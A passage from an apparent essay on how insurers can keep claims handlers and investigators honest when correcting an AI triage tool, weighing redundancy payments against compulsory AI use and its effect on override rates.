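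The minimum is necessary because a system can remove the incentive to strategise by being equally bad for everyone. If a video site recommends only videos that all its users dislike, users will honestly ignore them, but they have no reason to stay. If the insurer announces that it will close the claims department in June whatever happens, handlers gain nothing by distorting the data, but they also gain little by checking carefully.

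Cen and colleagues recommend giving users a choice of algorithms and a way to explain themselves. If handlers could tell the provider that the triage tool confuses roofs with fences, they wouldn't need to reject every storm claim to change its advice.

An employer who plans job cuts will find the conditions harder to meet. Suppose a fraud investigator is the only person at an insurer who knows her methods, and she values keeping her job at 100. If she corrects the AI tool honestly, she has a 60% chance of keeping it. If she withholds what she knows, the chance rises to 90%, but the extra trouble subtracts 5 from her payoff. Honesty is therefore worth 60 to her and withholding is worth 85, so the first condition fails.

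A redundancy payment can change this. If the insurer promises to pay her an amount S whenever it cuts her job, honesty is worth 60 + 0.4S to her and withholding is worth 85 + 0.1S. Honesty becomes the better choice once S is above about 83. An ordinary handler, whose corrections are a small part of the data, would need a smaller payment because her own clicks barely affect her chances of losing her job.

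An employer planning job cuts can still give workers a reason to be honest if it shares enough of the gains. But the payment might use up much of the saving, and the investigator has to believe that the employer will pay. Cen and colleagues argue that people trust someone to consider their interests only if they think that person values a continuing relationship, and an employer planning to dismiss her may not value one. A contract or collective agreement that she could enforce in court would be more convincing than a statement from the chief executive.

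### Making AI use compulsory

Many employers instead threaten workers who don't adopt AI. Writer (2026) reports that 60% of the executives it surveyed planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% said people who refused to become proficient would not be considered for promotion. But 69% said their company was already making layoffs because of AI, so a worker who complies may lose her job anyway.

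The executives' main reason is productivity. In the survey, 87% said their best AI users were at least five times as productive as employees who weren't embracing it. The time savings in the same survey suggest a much smaller difference. The heaviest users saved nearly nine hours a week and the slowest adopters two, which would make the heavy users about 17% more productive in a 40-hour week. They might also do better work or take on new kinds of task, but those gains would have to account for nearly all of a fivefold gap. Executives are under pressure too, since 64% of chief executives feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead their company through the change.

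Oversight is a better argument for requiring workers to use the tool. If handlers had to open the triage tool on every claim, the quality team would get feedback on the hard claims, not just the easy ones. An employer also can't fairly judge a tool that half the staff refuse to try.

However, the threat of dismissal would probably make people less candid. A handler who often rejects the tool's advice may look like someone who won't use AI, and the flood specialist would be among the first suspects. Suppose fear halves the rates at which careful handlers override the tool, from 80% to 40% for wrong recommendations and from 2% to 1% for right ones. If the tool is still wrong on 5% of claims, the overall override rate falls from 5.9% to just under 3%. Managers could take this drop as proof that compulsion has worked, although handlers now miss 300 errors in 10,000 claims instead of 100.

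The evidence for this effect is indirect, coming from experiments such as Almog's and cases such as the padded usage figures at Amazon. Even May Habib, chief executive of Writer, which sells AI agents, says that "layoffs are not a viable AI strategy".

An employer can require workers to consult an AI's advice without requiring them to agree with it. The insurer could make every handler open the recommendation and record a decision, while protecting their right to reject recommendations as often as they think necessary. Handlers could still open the advice without reading it, so the insurer would still need seeded cases to check.
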